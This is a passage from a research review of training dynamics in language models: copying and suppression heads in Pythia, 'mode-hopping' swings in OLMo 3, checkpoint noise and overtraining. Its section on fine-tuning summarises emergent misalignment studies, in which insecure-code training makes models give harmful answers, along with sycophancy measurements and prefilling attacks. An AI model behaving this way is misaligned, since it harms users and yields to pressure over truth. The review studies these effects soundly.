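Dahiya and Blondin looked for the cause by replacing the outputs of attention heads. The results depend on the replacement. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's usual output. An output taken from another prompt may carry over that prompt's name. For their main test, Dahiya and Blondin therefore used each head's average output over many prompts in which no name appeared twice. This removes what the head contributes to the particular prompt but keeps what it contributes to all of them.

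To avoid choosing heads that looked harmful only by luck, they screened all 144 heads on one set of prompts and kept those whose replacement improved both the right name's probability and its lead over two other names. They ranked the remaining heads on a second set and chose 21. After fixing the list, they built the averages and measured the effect, using separate names and sentence patterns for each.

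This replacement raised the margin by 0.80 nats. The same procedure raised it by 0.285 nats in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.381 nats in the 1-billion-parameter model. The largest effect, 0.80 nats, is about the size of that model's average preference for the wrong name, although the two figures come from different prompts. Without the copying, the model would probably have been close to undecided, as expected if it had not yet learned the rule.

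As a check, they built 200 other sets of heads that paid similar attention to the names and had similar outputs. On a fresh set of prompts, the chosen heads raised the margin by 1.09 nats, and none of the 200 raised it by more than 0.06. The check was less convincing in the 160-million-parameter model they had trained separately, where the best of the 200 did almost as well as the chosen set (0.316 against 0.319).

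These are the heads that pass on whichever name they read. Replacing the first *John* with *Mary* lowered the logit for *John* by 2.03 and raised the logit for *Mary* by 2.26. Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the model gives a name an extra boost for appearing twice, and found that two mentions raised a name's logit by less than the sum of their separate effects. The shortcut therefore seems to be plain copying, with no preference for repetition.

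The model failed even though it had information about the repetition. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026), an earlier workshop paper on the same dip, reports that a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal state, with 99 per cent accuracy, whether the second name was a repeat. The classifier already reached about 89 per cent on an untrained model, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. But when Dahiya and Blondin removed the information that such a classifier uses, the model's accuracy at the low point fell further, from 31.7 to as little as 23.0 per cent. The information was apparently helping a little, though not enough to outweigh the copying.

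### The head that suppresses

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the head that contributes most to the right answer at the end of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, replacing that head's output with an average lowered the margin by 2.66 nats and left accuracy at 78 per cent. The head gives 93 per cent of its attention to the second *John* and lowers the logit for that name. It gave the second *John* less than 1 per cent of its attention at step 2,000 and 85 per cent by step 3,000, when the model had begun to recover.

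*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) examines a head of this kind in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict *love* after "All's fair in love and", the head attends to the earlier *love* and makes the word less likely, which leaves more probability for *war*. Heads like this lower loss on ordinary text, which helps to explain why further training corrects the preference for the repeated name. The GPT-2 head responds to words the model is already inclined to predict, so it would have little effect before the model could copy, which may be why copying develops first. Dahiya and Blondin consider this possible but say the order could also come from the training data.

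A head that becomes active as the score recovers might contribute little to the recovery. To test this, the researchers took the suppressing head's weights from the end of training and put them into the model at its low point, leaving all other weights unchanged. Unlike replacing the head's output, this parameter transplant requires the early model to compute that output from its own, less developed internal vectors.

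| Pythia model | Margin at low point | After transplant | End of training | Improvement recovered | Recovered with eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 35% | −5% |
| 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 68% | 11% |
| 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 41% | 6% |

The fifth column gives the share of the eventual improvement produced by transplanting one head. Accuracy rose to 69, 89 and 81 per cent, respectively. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads did much less than transplanting the suppressing head alone (last column), so late weights don't help just because they are late. Multiplying the output of the early version of the suppressing head by 16 raised accuracy only from 31.7 to 36.3 per cent, so the head had to learn to do something new. In the 410-million-parameter model, also transplanting eight heads that promote the right name raised the share of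 the eventual improvement from 68 to 88 per cent, so most of the recovery there comes from a small number of heads.

Experiments like these can underestimate a head's importance because other parts of the model compensate for its loss. McDougall and colleagues call this self-repair. For example, if a researcher removes a copying head, a suppressing head has less to suppress, and the two changes partly cancel. This matters little at the low point, when the suppressing head is barely active. But Dahiya and Blondin also found that replacing the copying heads had much less effect later in training. Self-repair is one possible reason, so the smaller effect doesn't prove that the copying had faded.

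### What copying does for training loss

Copying counts as a shortcut only if it lowers loss on the training text, and Dahiya and Blondin did not measure whether it does. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) provide some of the missing evidence in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the text used for Pythia, one of them normally. For the other, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same passage, because a model could predict those tokens by copying. Such tokens made up 31.7 per cent of the text.

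At step 5,000, the normal model had a validation loss of 2.67 and the model with less reason to copy had a loss of 3.76. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, reached 2.70, so having fewer tokens to learn from does not explain the difference. Copying therefore lowers the loss by roughly a nat per token, which is a very large amount in pretraining.

The normal model's habit of copying also seems to have lowered its scores where copying could not work. Şahin and colleagues tested the first two models on 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with a few worked examples in the prompt. When none of the examples contained the right answer, the normal model scored 15.1 per cent and the other scored 22.1. When the examples could contain it, the normal model was slightly ahead, by 20.6 to 19.5. The test compares two models rather than two checkpoints, and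 it concerns repeated sequences rather than a single repeated name. Still, it makes it very plausible that a model learns to copy because copying lowers average loss, and then copies where it shouldn't.

*John* is a poor prediction as well as a wrong answer, so suppressing it should lower loss. The recovery is therefore what one would expect from more training.

### An early failure that can last

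Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, give Pythia's batch size as 2.1 million tokens, so step 2,000 comes after about 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the run. The model had also never done better than chance before the dip, so it had no rule to lose. It learned the simple strategy first and the full rule later. This is the usual order, not a case of late acquisition or late takeover.

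The experiments also provide stronger evidence about the recovery than about the decline. In the separately trained model, which has the most closely spaced checkpoints, the copying heads were already lowering the score at the earliest checkpoint tested, step 1,800, so Dahiya and Blondin did not observe the harm begin. An untrained model has not learned to copy names, so it is reasonable to infer that the growth of copying pulled the score below chance, but the experiments directly show only that copying kept the score down and suppression raised it.

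How long the failure lasts depends on the training. Dahiya and Blondin trained two small models on ordinary web text, and in both the average margin was negative for long stretches. One model's margin was slightly positive after 200,000 steps, when its run ended, and the other's was still −0.23 when its run ended at step 105,000. Neither model developed a strong preference for the right name, and accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent.

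Another experiment mixed examples of the task into the training text. Without any examples, the model never learned the rule. When examples made up 5 or 15 per cent of the sequences, accuracy on unfamiliar names dipped to about 46 per cent and then recovered to about 90. At 30 per cent there was no dip. The dips are small for a test of only 300 prompts, but they appeared in all three runs at both 5 and 15 per cent. A model apparently copies in the wrong places for longer when its training text contains few examples where copying is wrong.

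The same kind of preference can last much longer on a harder task. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that define endings for made-up words: "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. The prompt gives "big one zud" as *zud-or-um*, and the model has to produce the word for "big many wug". The right answer is *wug-or-nak*, but copying the ending from the nearest example gives *wug-or-um*. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, roughly 350 times as far into training as the low point on the name task. In eleven of sixteen other series of checkpoints, accuracy never passed the paper's threshold.

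Copying is only part of the problem on that task. Yang and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty that almost stopped ten copying heads from attending to the misleading ending, but the model still could not write the right form. Removing a shortcut restores a score only if the model has another way to reach the answer. In the name task, the right answer is already in the prompt, so a modest change in how strongly the model prefers one name over the other is enough to restore the score.

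### Whether the preference could return

The recovered Pythia models still depend heavily on suppression, so the preference for the repeated name could return late in training if the suppressing heads weakened. Tigges and colleagues followed the same task through all 300 billion tokens and did not see this happen. Once a model began to learn the task, its performance held up apart from minor fluctuations, even though individual heads changed roles. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The model's overall performance remained stable because other heads took over, so a late change in one head is weak evidence that performance will decline.

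Yang and colleagues report that in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the requested value ("many" in the example above) came to influence the answer more than the misleading ending did, but the ending later regained some of its influence. The model still finished above their accuracy threshold, so this was not a late failure.

Parameter transplants could also test directly for a late takeover. If a few heads were responsible, copying their weights from the earlier, better checkpoint into the later one should restore much of the lost score, and the reverse transplant should lower the earlier checkpoint's score. The small Pythia models that lose the pronoun rule would be good candidates for this test.

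## Sudden swings between shallow patterns and reasoning in OLMo 3

The Pythia models stopped favouring the repeated name and kept the right answer from then on. Larger models can switch back and forth between a shallow pattern and the right answer, even after trillions of tokens. Wen and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model simple subtractions, preceded by worked examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on. The model got 81 per cent of the subtractions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none at 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent at 2.21 trillion.

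The researchers scored each item by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the correct answer and to the next number in the sequence. A model with no preference would get about half of the items right, so a score of zero means that the model favoured the next number every time. OLMo 3 scored zero about 40 per cent of the way through its training, whereas the Pythia dip came after 1.4 per cent. The loss curve looked stable throughout. That is less surprising given that training grew by less than 1 per cent between 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens, and the loss hardly moves in that time.

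Wen and colleagues use "mode-hopping" to describe a model's sudden, repeated switches during pretraining between matching a shallow pattern and doing what the task requires. They first described it in a blog post in May 2026 and in a longer paper that September. In the blog post, they define the modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits", but in the paper they refer only to two kinds of computation. The paper's wording fits the evidence better, since nearly all of the evidence comes from the models' answers rather than their internals.

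### Six prompt tests

The study covers Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. All four had far more training text than the usual rule of thumb recommends for their size (9 to 90 times as much), so the swings are not a sign of undertraining. There are six kinds of test, with 27 datasets between them:

| Test | What comes before the question | Question | Shallow answer | Right answer |
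|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | Film reviews with the labels swapped | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repetitive answer | Equations that all have the solution 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answer | Sums with the answers 1 to 32, in order | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Truthy answer | Obviously true or false claims, with labels | Silver conducts electricity better than copper | False | True |
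| Intuitive answer | Nothing | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Multi-hop persona | About 90 facts about an unnamed person, such as the alias "Wolf" and a dog called Blondi | Who is your doctor? | None defined | Theo Morell (Hitler's doctor) |

Model size made a large difference. With flipped labels on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the smaller models scored below 50 per cent throughout training, while the larger ones often followed the examples. When every example had the same answer, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model scored close to zero on counting letters throughout pretraining. It also kept giving the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem and a similar one about lily pads. The 32-billion-parameter model solved such problems only at some checkpoints. Small models therefore tend to keep giving the shallow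 answer, and a model has to be capable enough to avoid that answer before it can start switching between shallow patterns and reasoning.

The persona test produced some of the widest swings, but it is the least useful for studying shortcuts. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the 32-billion-parameter model identified Hitler from the facts about 90 per cent of the time. Yet its accuracy on questions that required it to use that identity, such as the name of his doctor, moved between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints. There are only five questions for each person (the model answers each one 200 times), so a swing that large means about four questions changed. And because no particular wrong answer is expected, a failure doesn't show whether the model followed a misleading cue or simply didn't make the connection.

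In the truthy test, a change in how readily the model answers "True" could be mistaken for a change in how it judges truth. The correct answer is always "True" for the 287 surprising facts and "False" for the 277 common misconceptions, so a growing preference for "False" would lower the score on the facts and raise the score on the misconceptions. Only a fall in both scores at the same checkpoint would suggest that the model had started judging statements by whether they sound true.

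### Swings after fine-tuning

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a checkpoint's behaviour affects what it learns from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset. One test measured out-of-context reasoning. They fine-tuned checkpoints on the inputs and outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name, then asked what the function does. In another version, they fine-tuned checkpoints on the distances from "city123" to various cities, then asked which city "city123" is. No single training example contains the answer, so the model has to combine many of them with what it already knows.

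The other test was for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The narrow task here was writing insecure code. In this test, unlike in the prompt tests, the more general behaviour is the unwanted one.

Results on both varied sharply from checkpoint to checkpoint. For emergent misalignment, the same insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the internal representations needed for this kind of generalisation suddenly break and recover during pretraining.

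Some evidence suggests that the starting model matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But emergent misalignment also varies for other reasons. When Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained twelve open models on insecure code, only two became misaligned under both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Another three became misaligned under only one seed. A small effect that changes sign in models of 7 or 32 billion parameters is therefore about what one would expect, even if nothing had broken inside them. Wen and colleagues average over four seeds, which helps, but their results on emergent misalignment are weaker evidence than the prompt tests.

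### Is it noise?

Wen and colleagues checked whether scores jumped around like this on every test, in which case the swings would be weak evidence about shortcuts. They ran the same checkpoints on ten ordinary datasets, covering sentiment, topics, mathematical word problems and general knowledge, and scored them in the same way. Accuracy on these datasets stayed smooth across checkpoints.

Putting the correct labels in the prompt is close to an ideal control for the flipped-label test. The models then reliably scored between 80 and 100 per cent on the same kind of reviews. They could still read the reviews and use the labels, so the swings come from the conflict between the examples and the usual meaning of the labels. The subtraction test has no control this close, because the ordinary datasets don't include the same subtractions with the examples in a random order. The model probably didn't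 forget how to subtract and learn it again within 40 billion tokens, but that comparison would easily settle the matter.

As another check, Wen and colleagues had a language model reword two sets of film reviews. Scores on the different wordings rose and fell together across checkpoints. If the swings were random errors on individual items, rewording the items should have changed which checkpoints did well.

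Other researchers have argued that some sudden jumps in ability appear only because accuracy is all-or-nothing, while the probability of the right answer improves gradually. To check whether this explained the swings, Wen and colleagues plotted the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the shallow one, and the swings remained.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which the right answer barely leads at one checkpoint and barely trails at the next. But the log-probability margin may still have changed only modestly. With only two candidate answers, a fall in the margin from +1.5 to −1.5 nats moves the difference in probability from +0.64 to −0.64, which looks like a complete reversal on a graph.

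### How small a shift could cause the swing

The fall from 81 per cent to zero gives some idea of how far the margins moved. If the margins on the 494 subtractions follow a normal distribution, their average has to be 0.88 standard deviations above zero for 81 per cent to be positive, and about 2.6 below zero for fewer than one in 200 to be positive. The average would therefore have moved by about 3.5 standard deviations.

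The size of the required shift in nats depends on how much the items' margins vary. The items are all short subtractions after the same sort of prompt, so their margins may be similar. If the standard deviation is 0.5 nats, a shift of 1.7 nats would be enough, which is comparable to the decline in the web-trained pronoun models. If it is 2 nats, the shift would have to be about 7 nats, and a change that large within 20 billion tokens would be remarkable. Wen and colleagues report accuracies and differences in probability but not margins, so either standard deviation is possible.

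There are reasons to think that long prompts make a model's answers unusually sensitive. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, up to 128 examples of an unusual behaviour and measured how likely it was to go along with them. They could predict this accurately with a formula for the log-odds:

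log-odds of following the examples = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and b is the model's initial inclination. The middle term is the effect of steering, which adds a vector of strength m to the model's activations. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The probability is an S-shaped function of the sum of these terms, so near the crossing point, a small change in any of them can switch the behaviour almost completely. A version of the flipped-label test gave similar results. Bigelow and colleagues changed the prompts and activations of finished models, but there is no obvious reason why a bit more pretraining couldn't change the same quantities.

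In the subtraction test, the examples fit both explanations, since 1, 2, 3 and so on are the correct answers as well as the next numbers. An ideal reader who couldn't tell whether the prompt was an arithmetic exercise or a counting sequence would judge each explanation by how much probability it gave the answers so far. If counting gave each answer a probability of 0.99 and arithmetic gave it 0.95, the 32 examples together would favour counting by 32 × ln(0.99/0.95), or 1.3 nats. If a little more training reversed the two probabilities, the examples would favour arithmetic by 1.3 nats instead, so a change of four percentage points in each probability would shift the margin by 2.6 nats. Real models give each additional example less weight, so the effect would be smaller, but the calculation shows how a long prompt can turn a slight change in a model into a large change in its answers.

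Even if the shift were small, the failure would be real, since the model still gives the wrong answer every time. But a small shift would mean that the model had two nearly balanced tendencies and that ordinary fluctuations in training were enough to tip it from one to the other, rather than that it lost a way of reasoning and then regained it.

### A single step and five averaged checkpoints

Training is a likely source of these swings. With a large learning rate (the setting that determines how far each step moves the weights), the weights can bounce from side to side across a valley in the loss while moving slowly along it. If a model's behaviour depended on which side it was on, this bouncing would make its behaviour swing too.

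To test this, Wen and colleagues trained a checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model for one more step on random pretraining documents, using various batch sizes and learning rates. The answer probabilities hardly changed, even at a learning rate of 0.01, so the behaviour doesn't flip from one step to the next.

But the model took about 2,500 training steps between the checkpoints at 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens. Its learning rate peaked at 0.0006, so the largest step in the test moves the weights roughly as far as 17 ordinary steps in the same direction. The test therefore gives little evidence about a drift that builds up over hundreds or thousands of steps.

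They also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints. If the weights were fluctuating around a stable centre, the average should be close to it and behave more consistently. On the successive-answer test, averaging made the swings smaller but did not remove them.

This result is hard to interpret because the partial improvement suggests that averaging cancels some of the movement, but it is unclear whether averaging more checkpoints would cancel the rest. A stronger test would train both the good checkpoint and the bad one on the same text while lowering the learning rate to zero, then check whether they still disagree. This should remove most of the random movement, so any remaining disagreement would probably reflect a lasting difference in how the two models work.

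### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues prefer to explain mode-hopping by limited capacity. A model has a limited number of weights, so circuits that solve a task in general must compete for them with shallow circuits learned early in training. The text in each stretch of training then determines which circuits dominate. Larger models have more room for both, which would explain why they give the general answer more often.

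On this account, performance collapses when an old shortcut takes over and recovers when that takeover reverses. The model could copy, count and recognise cheerful words long before 2 trillion tokens, so the collapses don't come from learning these shortcuts late. This account fits well with simplicity bias, and it implies that the final score depends partly on where in a swing training stops.

The main weakness is that nobody has found the competing circuits. Dahiya and Blondin could alter the attention heads that produced the wrong name, and Li and Sreedhar tracked the margin through the collapse, but Wen and colleagues infer the competition from answers alone. Their conflict items show which pattern the model followed, but not whether one mechanism displaced another or both were active throughout, with slightly different strengths.

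It is also unclear why the larger models do better at a given number of tokens. Each token takes more computation in a larger model, and when Wen and colleagues plotted the results against total computation, the larger models no longer had an advantage. Their advantage at equal tokens could therefore come from the extra training computation or from having room for more circuits. The results at equal computation don't refute the capacity explanation, because a large model has then seen less text than a small one.

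### Each dataset swings separately

Wen and colleagues calculated how closely scores on different datasets moved together across checkpoints. The correlations within each kind of test were usually low, though they were higher in the larger models. The low correlations are evidence against a general mode, which would make a checkpoint that failed one test tend to fail similar ones.

With flipped labels, the correlation between IMDB and SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews, was 0.43, while the correlation between sentiment and topic datasets was below 0.1. So a checkpoint that ignores swapped labels on film reviews may follow them when separating health questions from computer questions. The word "mode" is misleading here because it suggests one switch for the whole model. If a single competition between copying and reasoning caused the swings, it would have to turn out differently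 for each dataset at the same point in training. This makes it a less natural explanation than many separate margins drifting up and down.

Wen and colleagues suggest that results on IMDB and SST-2 differ because IMDB reviews are much longer and contain more words like "happy" and "sad", which push the model towards the usual label. That is plausible, but their prompts also contained fewer examples for IMDB (24) than for SST-2 (64). Fewer examples give the model less evidence that the labels are swapped, so it should use the usual labels more often on IMDB even if reviews from both datasets pushed it towards them equally. Testing both datasets with 24 examples would separate the two explanations.

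### Choosing the training text

The random order of the text counts against the claim that the text in each stretch decides the outcome. Wen and colleagues themselves cite the shuffling as a reason why changes in the data can't account for the swings. Any two stretches of 20 billion tokens should be very similar. A kind of sentence that appears once in a million tokens would turn up about 20,000 times in each, give or take 0.7 per cent. Only rare material would vary much. Something that appears once in a billion tokens would turn up about 20 times, give or take 22 per cent.

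One of their experiments nevertheless suggests that the training text matters. They took an intermediate checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model and continued its pretraining on three selections of the original data. One was random, one was text that had coincided with better scores on the subtraction test in the original run, and one was text that had coincided with worse scores. On random text, the model's score kept swinging. On the text linked to better scores, the model settled on the right answers, and on the text linked to worse scores, it settled on the next number in the sequence.

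This is the only causal evidence in the study. If the swings were only random movement of the weights, text that coincided with an upswing should have no special effect when the model trains on it again from a different starting point. But the text pushed the model in the same direction both times, which suggests that something in the text was responsible.

Wen and colleagues rightly describe the experiment as preliminary. It used one checkpoint, and the same test both guided the selection of text and measured the result, so it doesn't show that the selected text improves reasoning in general. They also don't identify what the helpful and harmful text contains. One guess is that numbered lists encourage counting and pages of worked sums encourage arithmetic. Until someone finds the relevant material and removes it, the experiment is better evidence that the data has an influence than that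 circuits compete for capacity. In the paper's abstract, they write that the data "may decide" which circuits win, but in the blog post's abstract they write "decides".

### The checkpoints at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens

Swings on artificial puzzles would matter more if they predicted how a model turns out after further training. To test this, Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did consistently worse. This pair fits the claim about falling loss better than the subtraction example does, because the worse checkpoint was trained on 400 billion more tokens.

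They first trained both checkpoints on worked solutions to mathematical problems, then tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They had also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its own solutions are right, but the written reasoning quickly became too short to be useful. In a separate experiment, they trained both checkpoints as general assistants on 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 about safety. They then tried prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful reply and lets the model continue.

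| Test after further training | 4.5 trillion tokens | 4.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA accuracy | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| Robustness to prefilling attacks | 53% | 21% |

The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final checkpoints from pretraining and from the specialised stage that follows it. Those later stages improved performance on problems like those in the training data, but not on GPQA or under attack. Wen and colleagues then tested a few more checkpoints from around the same time, and the one from 4.5 trillion tokens was still the best.

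The difference in robustness is large, but the 6.5-point difference on GPQA is less certain, because guessing gives 25 per cent and the benchmark is small. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points on the main set of 448 questions and nearly 5 on the most widely used subset, which has 198.

More important, the experiment compares two checkpoints from opposite extremes. They differ in many ways besides their puzzle scores, and two points and a few neighbours can't establish a link between those scores and later performance. A more convincing test would choose twenty checkpoints without looking at their scores, train them all further in the same way, and calculate the correlation, but that much training is expensive for a model of this size.

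*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows how a single checkpoint can mislead. At step 10,000, a first stage of training on artificial data seemed to improve one model's score on a grammar test by 2.93 points, but the average effect over six checkpoints was −0.28 points. When the study averaged scores over several downstream tasks, single checkpoints and longer averages mostly agreed, so the risk of being misled is greatest for individual tests.

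Some independent evidence supports the idea that checkpoints can differ in ways their ordinary scores don't show. *No Second Run* (2026) compared 23 checkpoints before and after fine-tuning and found that their earlier scores did not fully predict how much they would gain. It didn't use anything like the six prompt tests, so it doesn't show whether those tests can predict what the scores miss.

### Evidence from other models and other teams

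Apertus also swings on all six prompt tests, so the swings are unlikely to come from some peculiarity of Olmo 3's training. But its checkpoints are too far apart to show how sudden the swings are. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model has a checkpoint roughly every 210 billion tokens, compared with every 4 billion for the smaller Olmo 3 model. The collapse on the subtraction test came and went within 40 billion tokens, so most dips that short would fall between two Apertus checkpoints. A change from one Apertus checkpoint to the next could equally be gradual.

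Wen and colleagues have released their code and data, but as of early December 2026 no other team seems to have published a replication or a detailed criticism. The closest independent evidence comes from *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models give in when a prompt pressures them to change an answer. It tests whether the questions on which a model gives in most at one checkpoint are the same at the next. The scale runs from 0, where one checkpoint adds nothing to what the answers without pressure already show, to 1, where it fully predicts the next. The typical value for Olmo, Apertus and SmolLM3 during pretraining was between 0.01 and 0.13.

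In three families of models, the effect of a misleading prompt on a particular question can change almost completely between neighbouring checkpoints. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that such behaviour is unstable, but the instability is of a different kind. A model can be misled on a different set of questions at every checkpoint while its overall score stays the same, whereas in the subtraction test all the items failed together. The pattern also isn't universal. In K2-Horizon, another model, the same measure was 0.60 for the 3.7-billion-parameter version and 0.43 for the 7-billion one, although those figures come from after general pretraining, a stage that Wen and colleagues left out.

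## Other reasons scores fall while loss falls

A score can drop between two checkpoints for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Some drops are due to chance. Others appear only after further training, or only because the developers changed the training text. Telling these drops apart from those caused by a harmful shortcut takes more than a graph of one score against training steps, but a few extra measurements are usually enough.

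### Fluctuation between checkpoints

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tracked seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Scores on nine kinds of task generally improved over the long run, but on all except translation they rose and fell between checkpoints until the end of training. Some of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers to individual questions settled down, but many were still switching between right and wrong late in the run. Larger models were not consistently steadier.

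These fluctuations can look like a late decline. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter run, the multiple-choice score averaged 50.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If the fluctuations were independent and normally distributed, two checkpoints picked at random would differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time, and the best and worst of twenty checkpoints would typically be about 11 points apart. A researcher who compares the best checkpoint with the last one will therefore usually find a decline, even if the model's underlying ability hasn't changed.

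The different kinds of task also seem to fluctuate separately, much as the datasets in the Olmo 3 study did. Excluding translation, their standard deviations average 1.9 points, so their mean would vary by about 1.9 points if they all rose and fell together, and by about 0.7 if they were independent. The overall score, which includes translation, varied by 0.6. This looks like many small, unrelated changes rather than a model getting better and worse overall.

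Nishida and colleagues tried two ways of steadying the scores. One was to average the weights of up to 20 consecutive checkpoints and test the resulting model. The other was to keep the checkpoints separate and take their most common answer, which works only when there are a few fixed options. Both reduced the fluctuation, in total scores and on single questions. Their explanation is that neighbouring checkpoints are so close together that the score changes roughly in a straight line between them, which gives

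score of the averaged weights ≈ average of the separate scores

A moving average can't jump around more than the numbers that go into it, so the averaged model should be steadier.

That is probably only part of the explanation, because the averaged models also scored slightly higher in most categories, and averaging scores would not raise them. Averaging the models may also cancel some of the random movement that a high learning rate causes. If so, lowering the learning rate should help in the same way. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) found that it did help in *LLM-jp-4*, a report on two Japanese models. They split off branches from the smaller model's main run at several points and lowered the learning rate to zero on each, and scores rose quickly every time.

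Averaging removes only the changes that reverse within the averaged stretch. A shortcut that took over and stayed would lower the score of every checkpoint in that stretch, so the decline would remain after averaging. In Olmo 3, averaging only made the swings smaller. The answers that changed also help distinguish fluctuation from a growing shortcut. Fluctuation turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right on all sorts of items, while a growing shortcut mostly turns right answers wrong, and does so on conflict items.

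### Models that become harder to fine-tune

Extra pretraining can improve a model's scores and still make it perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, scores on every task they tested improved with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3 per cent worse than the one with 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 per cent worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance was about the same as that of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this effect "catastrophic overtraining", though the losses were small.

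They think longer pretraining makes a model's abilities more fragile. To test this, they trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The same noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. As pretraining increased, the loss of the noisy models fell and then rose, because the extra damage eventually outweighed the benefit of more pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed, sufficiently high learning rate produced the same pattern.

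Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain the damage by the curvature of the loss. Late in pretraining, the loss has little slope left, so a small change to the weights raises it by about

½ × (size of the change)² × κ

where κ is the curvature in the direction of the change. Suppose that more pretraining lowers a model's loss from 2.50 to 2.47 but doubles κ, so that the same fine-tuning now adds 0.10 nats instead of 0.05. After fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint has a loss of 2.55 and the later one 2.57. The better base model has become the worse fine-tuned one.

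Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the increase in curvature to lowering the learning rate as pretraining goes on. In a valley of the loss with constant curvature *h*, a step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If *h* is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots and ends up further from the bottom than it started. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of sharply curved valleys, and lowering it lets the model enter them. Language models train with noisier and more complicated algorithms, and Rofin and colleagues say there is no definitive proof that the same rule applies to them, though some evidence fits.

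In the small-model experiments, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, which seems to count against this explanation, because the final rate can't be what made the longer runs more fragile. But they lowered the rate gradually over the whole of each run, so longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, and that may have made them more fragile.

Reducing curvature helps, as expected if curvature is the problem. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. When they fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model trained this way on code, its pretraining loss rose by 0.1 instead of 0.5, for the same performance on the code. They also used the method to train a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint, which had already seen 4 trillion tokens,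 on another 50 billion. The model then lost 31 per cent less of its earlier ability after fine-tuning on mathematics than it did with the standard method, and 40 per cent less after compression to four bits per weight.

Simpler changes also helped, though they sometimes made the base model worse. The small models forgot less when the learning rate fell only over the last 5 per cent of training, although lowering it over the last 20 per cent gave the lowest pretraining loss. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict for weight decay in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 140 tokens per parameter. Of the values they tried, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. They measured how well the model learned the new task, not how much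 it forgot, so the two studies may concern slightly different effects.

Testing the model before fine-tuning makes it easy to tell this kind of decline from one caused by a shortcut. If pretraining has strengthened a shortcut, the base model should already do worse on conflict items. If the base model's scores are still rising and only the fine-tuned versions get worse, fragility is the better explanation. Random noise is a second check, because a model can't learn a new cue from it.

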